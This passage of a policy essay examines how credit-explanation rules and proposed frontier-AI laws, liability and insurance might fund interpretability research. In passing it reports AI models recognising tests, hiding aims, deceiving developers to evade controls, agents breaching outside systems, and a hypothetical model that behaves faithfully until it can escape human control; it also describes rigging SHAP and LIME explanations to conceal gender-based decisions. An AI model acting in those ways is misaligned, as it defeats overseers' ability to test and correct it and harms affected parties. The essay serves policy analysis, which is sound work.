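Others used an unrestricted model and added a separate tool to explain each decision. The choice between these approaches depends mostly on money. Suppose a complex model would earn a lender $2m a year more than a scorecard, and buying, testing and documenting an explanation tool would cost $500,000. The lender will switch and buy the tool. A smaller lender that would gain only $300,000 will keep its scorecard.

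### From SHAP values to a refusal letter

The best-known explanation tool is SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017. It uses a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. The following example applies it to an invented credit application.

A lender approves anyone who scores at least 620, and an applicant scores 575. The CFPB's commentary allows the lender to compare her with people who only just passed. For simplicity, this example uses one typical person from that group, with a score of 625. SHAP has to divide the 50-point difference among the factors on which the two applicants differ.

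The difficulty is that factors can interact. The refused applicant uses 60% of her credit-card limits and has missed a payment, while the other person uses 30% and has missed none. Her card balances alone would lower her score by 20 points and the missed payment alone would lower it by 10, but together they lower it by 40, because the model deducts more for a missed payment when the applicant has more debt.

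SHAP starts with the person who passed and changes one factor at a time to the refused applicant's value. It does this in every possible order and averages the effect of each change:

φᵢ = average over all orders of [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here φᵢ is the SHAP value of factor i, S is the set of factors already changed, and v(S) is the model's score at that point. The card balances lower the score by 20 points if they change before the missed payment and by 30 if they change after it, so their SHAP value is the average, −25. The missed payment lowers the score by 10 or 20 points, so its SHAP value is −15. SHAP values always add up to the full difference in score.

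The first column of numbers below gives the full result. The second gives the result of the same calculation using all applicants as the comparison group, which the CFPB also accepts. Many of this lender's customers have a lot of debt, and the typical applicant uses 65% of their card limits and has a score of 600.

| Factor | Compared with someone who just passed | Compared with a typical applicant |
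|---|---|---|
| Card balances | −25 | +4 |
| Missed payment | −15 | −21 |
| Length of credit history | −12 | −12 |
| Recent applications for credit | −6 | −4 |
| Income | +8 | +8 |
| Total difference | −50 | −25 |

The lender would give card balances, a missed payment, length of credit history and recent applications for credit as its reasons for refusing her if it used the first comparison. If it used the second, it would leave out card balances, the largest item on the first list, because she owes slightly less than the typical applicant, though the model and the decision are the same. The CFPB accepts other methods if their results are substantially similar to those of its two examples, so a lender using SHAP would also have to check that its results meet that condition.

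Neither letter tells her how to get a loan. If she reduced her balances to 30% and had no missed payment, she would score 615 and the lender would still refuse her. She would also need to have made fewer recent applications, which would bring her to 621. The kind of explanation the European court suggested would include this.

The number of combinations to score grows from 32 with five factors to more than a billion with 30. Software therefore uses a shortcut for models made of decision trees and, for most others, estimates the values from a sample of combinations. The general form of SHAP needs only the model's outputs, so a lender can use it without doing any interpretability research.

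### Are the reasons accurate?

FinRegLab, a non-profit research group, worked with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford to test explanation tools from seven companies, along with free ones such as SHAP. In reports from 2022 and 2023, they applied the tools to credit models that ranged from simple to complex. In one test, they changed the factors a tool had named and checked whether the model's prediction moved more than when they changed others. Some tools did well on this test even with complex models, and others did poorly. No tool was best for every purpose, and the tools were less useful for telling applicants what to change.

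They also found that different tools could identify different factors for the same applicant. This is less alarming when the factors are closely related, such as total debt and card balances, because the model may be using either one as a measure of much the same thing. But the disagreement still leaves a lender some choice about which reasons to give. Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues reported in 2022 that 21 of the 25 data scientists they interviewed often found that explanation methods disagreed. Most had no principled way to decide between them.

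A lender could also manipulate the tool's explanations. In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues showed how to do this with SHAP and a similar method, LIME. Both tools test a model on artificial applicants, made by mixing values from different people, many of whom don't resemble real people. Slack's team built a model that could detect these artificial applicants. On German loan data, it decided real cases by gender and artificial ones by a harmless factor. The explanations then mostly pointed to the harmless factor, although the technique worked less well on SHAP than on LIME.

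This research contains no evidence that lenders do this, and an examiner who could read the model's code might notice the switch. But the lender usually chooses the tool, runs it and writes the letter, and the applicant sees only the letter. Letting a regulator see the protected details, as the European ruling requires, makes this deception riskier.

The failures US officials have found were more ordinary. Compliance Cohort's *CFPB Releases Winter 2025 Edition of Supervisory Highlights* summarises examinations of car lenders that used machine-learning scores. Many had not made sure they were selecting the right reasons for their credit decisions, or validated the method they used to select them. Examiners told them to test the method.

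Earnest, a student-loan company, paid $2.5m in 2025 to settle a case in Massachusetts. The state's allegations included discrimination, poor oversight and inaccurate refusal letters, so the $2.5m was not for the letters alone. National Law Review's *Massachusetts AG Settles Student Loan Lender AI Based Fair Lending Violations* attributes the inaccurate letters to limitations in the design of Earnest's system. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Massachusetts AG Reaches Settlement With Student Loan Company Earnest Operations LLC* (2025) notes that Earnest denied the allegations. The case shows that a state can still enforce accuracy in refusal letters now that the federal circulars are gone.

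Better interpretability would not have helped these lenders much. They needed to test the software they already had, and testing costs far less than new research.

### Rudin's case for readable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks lenders should use readable models instead of explaining complex ones. In her 2019 article on high-stakes decisions, she argues that if an explanation matched a model perfectly, the lender could make its decisions with the explanation alone. Any other explanation is sometimes wrong, and nobody knows in advance for which applicants.

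This objection is strongest against methods that replace a complex model with a simpler imitation. SHAP values add up exactly to the score difference, so they are correct in that sense. But they are a summary, and as the invented application shows, the summary depends on a choice of comparison that isn't part of the model.

Rudin also claims that readable models are often as accurate as complex ones. Her main evidence from lending is a 2018 competition run by FICO, the credit-scoring company, which supplied data on about 10,000 people who had applied to borrow against their homes. FICO asked entrants to build a complex model and explain it. Rudin's team instead built a readable one, which sorted the factors into ten groups, scored each group separately and combined the scores. The best complex models the team tried were less than 1% more accurate, which was within the margin of error.

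Her explanation is that when data are noisy, many different models predict about equally well, and a large enough collection of good models is likely to include a simple one. Whether somebody repays a loan depends on illness, divorce and redundancy, which no application form contains, so any model can learn only so much from the form.

The evidence suggests that the performance tax is close to zero, but a sample of 10,000 can't show that it is exactly zero. If the team held back 2,000 cases for testing and a model got 73% of them right, the standard error would be about one percentage point, as large as the difference being measured. Even a smaller difference would matter to a big lender. One that lost $300m a year on bad loans would save $3m if a better model reduced those losses by 1%. Andreas Fuster and colleagues studied millions of US mortgages and found that a machine-learning model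 predicted default modestly better than a standard statistical one. A more flexible readable model might have closed part of that gap.

There is also a development tax. Rudin accepts that readable models can take more computation and expert effort to build. She also points out that a company can charge for a secret model, whereas customers could copy a scorecard that fits on a page. A readable model might therefore be best for borrowers and lenders while earning less for the company that builds it. The same gap between private and social return discourages interpretability research.

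Her result probably doesn't carry over to language models. Rudin's claim was mainly about structured data with meaningful factors. In credit data, people have already done much of the interpretation by choosing and naming the columns, whereas a language model has to form its own concepts from words, and those concepts have no labels. Text and code also contain far more to learn than a loan application does, so a simple model is much less likely to match a complex one. OpenAI's readable models needed at least 100 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability.

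### What the lenders' money bought

The duty to explain has created a good deal of compliance work and a market for explanation tools, though it is hard to separate what lenders spend on explanation from what they spend on better predictions. Zest AI, which sells lenders machine-learning models and the software to explain them, raised $200m in late 2024, about as much as Goodfire has raised in total. Most of its customers presumably want to approve more good borrowers, but they could not legally use its models if they couldn't give reasons for refusing applicants.

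The legal duty to explain has also kept credit models simpler than they would otherwise be. This may be its most useful effect, since a lender can read accurate reasons from a scorecard without any extra tool, and Rudin's evidence suggests that borrowers and lenders lose little when models are simpler.

The duty has led to much less research into how models work. The best example is from Agus Sudjianto's model-risk group at Wells Fargo, a large US bank. In 2020 the group showed how to divide a common type of neural network into regions, in each of which the network reduces to a simple linear formula. This is interpretability in the full sense, because the method uses the network's own weights. The group later released free software for building and checking readable models. But its job was to satisfy bank supervisors and protect Wells Fargo from bad models, and a refusal letter would not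 have required such thorough work.

The differences between the two rules probably explain their different results. Regulation B requires lenders to give a short list of factors, which recipients can't check. The penalties are also modest. Beyond actual losses, ECOA caps punitive damages at $10,000 for an individual and, in a class action, at the lesser of $500,000 or 1% of the lender's net worth. A profit-seeking lender will therefore use the cheapest method that produces an acceptable list. Under the 2011 guidance, by contrast, supervisors could question a bank's staff about the model itself, so a bank that wanted to use neural networks needed people who could answer.

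The change of April 2026 will test this explanation. If large banks keep paying for this kind of research now that supervisors won't criticise them for stopping, they were probably doing it for their own protection, whereas cuts would mean that they did most of it because of supervision. A few months is too short to tell.

A duty modelled on Regulation B would be even easier to satisfy with a language model. A lender using one to judge applications could ask it for four reasons and get fluent answers at almost no cost. The commentary would still require those reasons to be the ones that actually led to the refusal. To check that, someone would have to change the facts in the application and see whether the decision changed, or examine the model's activations. Lenders have often skipped such checks even for models with a few dozen inputs.

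## Disclosure laws and standards for frontier AI

Every US lender has to explain why it refuses credit, so none loses business to its rivals by explaining. A law requiring every frontier lab to examine its models could work the same way, because a lab that delayed a launch to do so would no longer lose customers to rivals that skipped the examination.

This argument is weaker for interpretability, which is mainly a development tax. The better reason to require the research is that society gains more from it than the company that pays for it. But lawmakers would then have to specify which research is worth requiring.

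### Amodei's case against mandatory tests

In April 2025 Amodei thought interpretability was so undeveloped that "it's not even clear what a prospective law should ask companies to do". He wanted governments to make companies disclose their safety and security practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. Companies could then learn from each other, and outsiders could see which ones behaved more responsibly.

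He also supported limits on chip exports to China, partly to allow more time for interpretability research. If democracies had a lead of a year or two, they could use some of that time to understand their models before building much more powerful ones. If the US and China reached powerful AI at the same time, he thought any slowdown would be essentially impossible.

Anthropic had made a similar argument in 2024 about SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor later vetoed. LessWrong's *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB 1047 amendments* quotes Anthropic's proposal to hold companies responsible for actual catastrophes instead of deciding which precautions they should take, since the industry was still working out best practices.

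The next two years supported this caution. Sparse autoencoders were a leading method in 2024. If California had required every lab to train them on its models that year, labs would have had to keep paying for the method even after Google DeepMind reported negative results in March 2025, until the legislature changed the law.

### What a law could ask for now

The tools of 2026 are better, but a compulsory scan would still prove little. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden aim. The scan never raises a false alarm and finds such an aim 13% of the time, about the success rate of Anthropic's natural language autoencoder without access to the training data. If the scan finds nothing, the chance falls only to 8.8%:

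(0.1 × 0.87) / (0.1 × 0.87 + 0.9) = 8.8%

A regulator who took the clean scan as proof of safety would be worse off than one who had never ordered it.

Amodei's objection is weaker against narrower duties. A law could now require a lab to:

- give outside evaluators access to a model's activations;
- estimate how often a model recognises a test, and publish the result and the method;
- report when a new model's chain of thought is harder to monitor than its predecessor's;
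- examine the model's internals after a serious incident and report what it found.

These duties don't require anyone to understand a whole model or use a particular method. They are feasible, at least for the largest companies, since Anthropic and OpenAI have already published some findings of this kind.

### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act comes closest to imposing duties like these. It has extra rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses such a risk. The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes how a company can comply.

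The EU's AI Act is binding, but its Code of Practice is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the Commission could begin enforcing the rules on 2 August 2026, but companies have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher.

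The safety chapter does not use the word "interpretability", but several provisions come close to it. Internal and external evaluators must have adequate access to the model, including "as appropriate" its activations and chain of thought. The company must also tell the EU's AI Office about important changes in the risks, such as the chain of thought becoming harder for people to read.

The company must also describe the limits of its safety measures. The chapter's example is that training on bad behaviour can make later bad behaviour harder to identify. OpenAI's researchers saw something similar when they penalised a model for suspicious reasoning. After a serious incident, the company has to analyse the root cause, including the factors that led to the model's outputs, and submit a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. It could probably meet this requirement with transcripts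 alone, but for some incidents it would learn more from activations.

The phrase "state of the art" may matter more in the long run. Evaluations must use at least state-of-the-art techniques to minimise the risk that a model deceives its testers, and the chapter defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, beyond accepted best practice. If reading activations became the best way to detect such deception, a company that tested only outputs would no longer comply, even if the code had not been amended. This is a fairly good answer to Amodei's objection, although a company and a regulator could argue for a long time about whether a new tool was state of the art.

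The chapter is vaguer about resources. It requires staff responsible for managing risks to have "appropriate" people, funds and computing power, but sets no minimum share. It also gives credit to companies that achieve equal or better safety more efficiently by other means, which could benefit a lab that has a good interpretability method or one that has found a way to do without it.

### California, New York and Illinois

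California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500m, which must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1bn of damage, in a single incident.

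Developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The maximum penalty is $1m per violation. The subjects that the law requires a framework to cover include risk thresholds and cybersecurity, but not interpretability.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, follows the Californian law closely and doesn't require interpretability work either. It gives companies 72 hours to report an incident and allows penalties of $1m for a first violation and $3m for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 also requires independent audits, which IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* identifies as its main difference from the other two.

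So none of the three states has specifically required even what Amodei asked for, that companies disclose how they use interpretability to test their models. A company that relies on such tests may have to mention them when it describes its risk assessments, but a company that runs none can describe whatever other methods it uses.

These laws passed partly because they required little that was new. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of frontier AI rules, found that the most demanding state bills had failed while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, saying it would formalise practices that the company and many of its competitors already followed. Such a law mainly stops companies from dropping these practices. A $1m fine would also give a profit-seeking lab little reason to start the $10m interpretability programme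 in the invented example.

A law that holds a company to its own framework can encourage it to promise less. Mowshowitz reproduces a complaint by Nathan Calvin that Anthropic was the first company to write a weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main safety policy, with no binding provisions on models it uses only internally. Amodei defended this as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility has some value for interpretability, since a lab that had promised in 2024 to use sparse autoencoders would later have wanted to change its plans. But a careful lawyer would probably advise a lab to leave interpretability out of its framework altogether.

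### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. It divides developers into three groups, and each group also has the duties of the ones before it:

| Developer | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
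| Large frontier | Over the past three years, revenue above $50m and at least $1bn spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; pay for an independent audit every year |
| Very large frontier | Over the past three years, revenue above $5bn and at least $10bn spent on AI development | Hire a licensed verifier to assess whether its safety measures are adequate, with a report at least every six months |

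Most violations would carry a penalty of up to $1m a day. At the maximum rate, a lab that refused a verifier access for ten days would owe as much as the hypothetical interpretability programme would cost. The Commerce Secretary could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and violating that order would carry a penalty of up to $10m a day.

The bill's sections on disclosure, audits and verification don't mention interpretability, and neither does the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. But verifiers could demand access to any systems and information they reasonably needed, which could include activations. A verifier could also lose its licence if advances in technology made its methods obsolete. As in the EU, interpretability could become necessary without a new law.

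The bill's definition of a critical safety incident might discourage a lab from looking inside its models. The definition includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The developer must report such an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to believe it has happened. A lab that examines activations will probably find more of these cases, and so have more to report, than one that doesn't. The verifier could correct this by insisting that every very large developer look for deception, but smaller developers would have no verifier.

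The bill's prospects are poor this year. It was referred to committee on 23 July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026), and by mid-September none of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Any bill that Congress has not passed when its current term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

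The proposal would also stop states from imposing new duties on frontier developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reporting. A state that later wanted labs to report on test awareness would probably be unable to require it. However, a new official in the Commerce Department could set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, and might use that power to require the same reporting. In *Congress Should Do Something*, legal scholar Charlie Bullock (2026) weighed this trade-off in an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act. He called it the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought it was harmful on balance as written because it would override so much state law.

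### Anthropic's leaked draft

In June 2026, Anthropic called for mandatory testing and independent evaluation of frontier models. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* quotes Anthropic's view that Congress should override state law only with a federal law at least as strong as the company's proposal. In October, Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress.

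According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1bn in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report an imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. Labs could pay the evaluators as long as the fee didn't depend on the results.

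Critics compared the draft unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) points out that evaluators could certify themselves and the department could never set standards for them. The department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model, and the court would give no deference to the department or the evaluators. The court would also have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public, but the draft didn't require it to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Hashim credits the draft with better provisions on security, containment failures and AI systems that automate AI research.

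The rule on court orders would affect the value of interpretability findings as evidence, though Hashim's comparison doesn't discuss interpretability. If a natural language autoencoder suggested that a model was planning sabotage, the developer's lawyers could point out that such tools sometimes invent details, and a judge might well refuse to act. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could issue a 45-day order on a preliminary finding and defend it at a hearing afterwards. That seems better suited to evidence that justifies concern but not certainty, though it also gives more power to an official who might abuse it.

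*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company agreed to change the bill. Anthropic's head of federal affairs told critics that its language on state law was "not precise enough".

### Disclosure, performance or a share of spending

Disclosure rules are the cheapest to comply with, and they don't require agreement about which methods work. But they may do less to help labs learn from each other than Amodei hoped. The FRONTIER Act would let a developer remove trade secrets and details of its "risk-prevention mechanisms" from published reports, and the useful details of an interpretability monitor could count as either. Without these exceptions, however, a lab would have to reveal its best methods to rivals, so it would have less reason to develop them.

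A performance standard sets a required result and lets companies use the cheapest method that achieves it. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would have verifiers judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, but somebody has to measure that risk. Showing with 95% confidence that a model fails less than once in 10,000 attempts takes about 30,000 tests without a failure.

Even then, the tests are informative only if the model behaves the same way in real use. If a model misbehaves in one real situation out of 1,000, but recognises nine tests out of ten and never misbehaves in those, testers would see one failure in 10,000 tests, a tenth of the true rate. Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 found signs that the model recognised when it was being tested. A serious performance standard would therefore give labs a reason to pay for interpretability, to check whether they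 can trust their other tests.

It would also need institutions that barely exist. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised OpenAI's proposed federal framework for specifying limits on state law in much more detail than measurement methods, risk thresholds and the bodies that would do the assessing. Amodei's question about what a law should require is still partly unanswered, even for ordinary testing.

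The third design sets how much companies should spend. In *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (2023), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and more than 20 other researchers called on major technology companies and public funders to devote at least one third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. This was an appeal rather than a draft law, and it listed interpretability among the problems that needed solving.

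If the one-third share were law, a company would have to spend a dollar on safety for every two it spent on other AI research. For a lab that saw no benefit in the safety work, this would make capabilities research 50% more expensive. The law would therefore slow the race as well as pay for safety. It would also require every lab to shift its budget at the same time, and a lab has little reason to do this alone.

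Anthropic reported that safety research used 6% of its research compute in one week in July. To raise that share to one third while keeping its other research the same, it would need almost eight times as much safety compute. For every 94 units of compute spent on other research, safety compute would have to rise from 6 units to 47.

The main objection to a spending target is that companies would relabel their work. A lab could count RLHF and much of its other product development toward the target. Wasteful projects would also count as much as useful ones. Interpretability has too few trained researchers to absorb a sudden increase in spending. Nobody has shown that one third is a better figure than a tenth or a half.

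A levy that went into a common research fund would avoid some of these problems, because the companies paying it wouldn't decide which projects counted. The FRONTIER Act already includes fees for large developers, but only to cover the cost of registering them. A performance standard with access to activations seems the most promising of the three designs for interpretability, provided that the assessors are competent.

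### Licensed private regulators

Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, and Gillian Hadfield, a law professor, proposed a way to find those assessors in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). They thought governments would struggle to keep up with AI or to hire enough experts. In their system:

1. The government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate.
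2. It licenses private regulators that can show that their methods achieve those outcomes.
3. Every AI company has to choose one of these regulators, pay for its services and follow its rules.
4. The government checks the regulators' results and withdraws licences from those that fail.

The regulators compete for customers, so they have a reason to invent cheaper and less intrusive ways of checking a model. This could create a market for interpretability that doesn't depend on a lab's curiosity about its own models. A regulator with a reliable probe for deception could approve a safe model sooner than a rival that needed months of testing. It could also spread the cost of developing the probe among the labs it serves.

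Companies may choose the most lenient regulator. Hashim quotes Bullock's warning that under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Clark and Hadfield rely on the government to prevent this by checking regulators' results, but catastrophes are too rare to expose a lenient regulator quickly. If each of five labs had a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year, a regulator serving all five would wait 20 years on average for its first one. The government would need to judge regulators on near misses and repeated tests instead.

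The FRONTIER Act's verifiers are a milder version of this idea. A very large developer could choose its verifier, but the verifier would need a licence and would have to prove its independence from the AI industry. It could recommend corrections but not order them. The developer would have 14 days to respond, and the verifier would then give an opinion on whether the response was adequate. The Commerce Department could order an extra assessment to check a verifier's findings, and could revoke the licence if models it had approved turned out not to be safe enough. The department could therefore act against a bad verifier without waiting for a catastrophe to expose it.

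### Evaluators inside the labs

Two companies have adopted something similar without a law requiring it. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access like that of its own employees. The company compared them to the examiners whom bank supervisors station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

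OpenAI followed in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They each work within an agreed scope and publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

The terms Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to are looser in some ways than the ones legislators have written. Under the EU code, companies that give outside evaluators access to their released models can't normally delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the government would see the full report even if the public didn't. Bank examiners also work for the state, and a bank can't dismiss them, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI entered their arrangements voluntarily and could presumably let them end.

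The voluntary arrangements still have advantages. They began without waiting for the main federal bill, which was stuck in the House, and a company may show more to people it has chosen than to an inspector. They could also help answer Amodei's question. If METR's staff or Goodfire's researchers discover which kinds of access reveal problems that ordinary tests miss, legislators will have something specific to require. But voluntary arrangements cover only the companies that agree to them, and a law would matter most for the rest.

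### Box-ticking, small firms and moving abroad

Companies may treat any of these rules as paperwork, as many lenders did with the reasons in their refusal letters. A rule's details can make this harder. The EU code requires a company to give the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the office asks. An official who reads them might notice that a test was too easy. A duty to let outsiders examine activations would also be harder to satisfy with paperwork than a duty to describe an interpretability programme, because the outsiders might find a problem.

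The burden on small companies is a weaker objection to the current laws, because the thresholds exclude nearly all of them. The FRONTIER Act's main duties begin at $1bn of spending on AI development, and even Goodfire has raised far less than that. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the EU safety chapter's drafters assumed that it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. They also warned that the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations might soon become unsuitable.

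Compliance could still be a burden for companies just above a threshold. If audits and evaluations cost $20m a year, they would add 6% to the costs of a company that spends $1bn on AI development over three years, but only 0.6% for one that spends $10bn. This favours the largest labs, which may be one reason some of them support regulation. The FRONTIER Act reduces the problem by reserving its most expensive requirement, continuous verification, for the top group.

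A strict rule might also drive development abroad if it applies where a company builds a model rather than where it sells it. The EU's duties apply to models on the EU market, so a lab that moves its researchers from Paris to San Francisco must still comply if it wants European customers. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the code may influence expectations in other countries too. But a company can withhold a product from Europe, and American and European rules don't apply to a Chinese lab that sells only in China.

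A lab could also avoid a rule about releases by keeping its best models for its own use. OpenAI's agents and Anthropic's Claude models both caused their most serious security incidents during tests, when no customer was using them. An interpretability requirement that began only at release would therefore come too late for some of the models that most need examining. The EU code covers development before a model reaches the market, and the FRONTIER Act would require verifiers to assess internal use.

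## Liability and insurance

SB 53 and similar laws make developers disclose their precautions in advance. Liability makes a developer pay after its model hurts somebody, but lets it choose how to prevent the next accident. This raises the share of the harm that the developer expects to bear. In the invented example, that share has to reach 25% before the $10m interpretability programme breaks even. How far liability raises the share depends on what an injured person has to prove.

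### Why negligence favours familiar precautions

Under negligence, a defendant pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. In 1947 Judge Learned Hand turned this into a formula, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident without it, and L is the loss. If a precaution only reduces the risk, the right-hand side becomes the reduction in expected loss. The interpretability programme costs $10m and would reduce the expected loss by $40m (20% × 1% × $20bn), so a lab that skips it fails the test.

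A claimant would still have trouble winning. In a real case nobody would know the 20% or the 1%, so the court would probably look at what other labs do and ask experts what a careful developer would have done. Hand ruled in 1932 that a whole industry can be careless, and held tug owners liable for not carrying radios, which few tugs had. But radios were cheap and were widely known to pick up weather forecasts. A lab accused of not using sparse autoencoders could cite Google DeepMind's negative results with them.

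Causation is an even bigger obstacle. The claimant usually has to show that the precaution would more likely than not have prevented the accident. The programme had a 20% chance of producing a working method, which would have cut the risk of an accident from 3% to 2%, preventing one accident in three. The programme therefore had about a 7% chance of preventing the accident, and the claimant needs more than 50%.

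A claimant could make a much stronger case against a lab for failing to run an existing monitor than for failing to develop a method that may not work. OpenAI, for example, thinks an existing monitor would have raised the alarm before its agents breached Hugging Face. The risk of a negligence claim therefore gives labs a good reason to run the monitors they already own, but almost no reason to develop unproven methods.

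Strict liability is a duty to pay for harm whether or not the defendant was careless. A lab that had to pay for all $20bn of the accident's damage would expect to save $40m by spending $10m on the programme, and no judge would have to decide whether interpretability was a reasonable precaution. The lab would still pay for ordinary testing first if that prevented more harm per dollar. It would also have a reason to hold back a model that remained dangerous after every sensible precaution. Under negligence, a careful lab could release that model without having to compensate the victims.

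Negligence law becomes more useful once a method has been shown to work. If most large labs used cheap misuse probes like Google's, a lab without them would struggle to defend itself against a negligence claim after an attack.

American courts already apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. Porcaro (2026) argues in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* that they should treat advanced AI the same way, because developers can't eliminate all of its risk to digital infrastructure. Kahn (2026) reports in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea* that the proposal was gaining support by October, but warns that it might not work, could restrict open-source AI, and might push AI companies into their customers' businesses. The worry about open source seems justified, since a developer can't monitor or recall copies of a model that anyone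 can download.

### Gabriel Weil's near-miss damages

Strict liability alone does little to deter the worst accidents. A company can't pay more than it owns, and after a large enough catastrophe there may be no courts to make it pay. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposes making developers pay for such risks before a catastrophe happens. When a model causes a small harm that could have been a disaster, the court would add punitive damages that reflect the risk of that disaster.

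Suppose a model has a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe that kills a million people. At $10m a life, the loss is $10 trillion and the expected loss is $100m. Suppose there is also a 1% chance that the same flaw causes a minor incident with $5m of damage. To make the lab bear the expected loss from the catastrophe, the punitive damages for that incident would have to be

$100m / 1% = $10bn

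This is 2,000 times the actual damage. In 2003 the US Supreme Court suggested that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the ordinary damages, so a punitive award for this incident would normally stay below $50m. Weil's summary, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, lists the limits on punitive damages and the need to prove negligence as the two main gaps in current US law.

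An interpretability method that halved the risk of both minor incidents and the catastrophe would save the lab $50m in expected punitive damages. But a filter that halved only the number of minor incidents would save as much, even if the catastrophe remained equally likely. Weil accepts this objection and wants the damages to depend heavily on how closely the small harm is connected with the large risk, so that a lab gains little by suppressing warning signs.

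A court would then need evidence of how closely an incident was related to a catastrophe, and interpretability could supply some. If activations showed that the Claude models that broke into other organisations' systems believed they were in a simulation, the incidents would be less closely related to a catastrophe than if the models knew the targets were real. Under Weil's scheme, the difference could be worth billions of dollars to Anthropic. The company would have a strong reason to study the question, and to stop studying it once it had a favourable answer.

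Near-miss damages work worst against a model that gives no warning. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* describes a system that serves its users faithfully until it has a chance to escape human control. Such a model causes no near misses, so its developer would pay no damages for them. Ordinary testing is also least likely to detect this kind of model, which is where interpretability would be most valuable.

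Liability for near misses also depends on someone being willing to sue. Hugging Face was the best-known victim of OpenAI's agents, but instead of suing, its chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100m of computing power and complete records of what the models had done, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that another party had sued OpenAI over its agents' attacks by the end of September, and that Anthropic considers liability for autonomous AI an open legal question.

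Many developers couldn't pay large damages. Character.AI, which runs a platform of chatbot characters, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 after families sued it over teenagers' suicides and self-harm. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court filing in which the company blames high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". Disney agreed to pay $20m for a licence to Character.AI's intellectual property, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. If a company worth $2bn causes a $20bn accident, it can pay for at most 10% of the harm, however strict the law is. Anthropic, with more than $100bn in hand, could pay the full $20bn.

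Weil proposes compulsory insurance. The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* outlines his current version, which would require developers to carry more insurance if their models have more dangerous capabilities.

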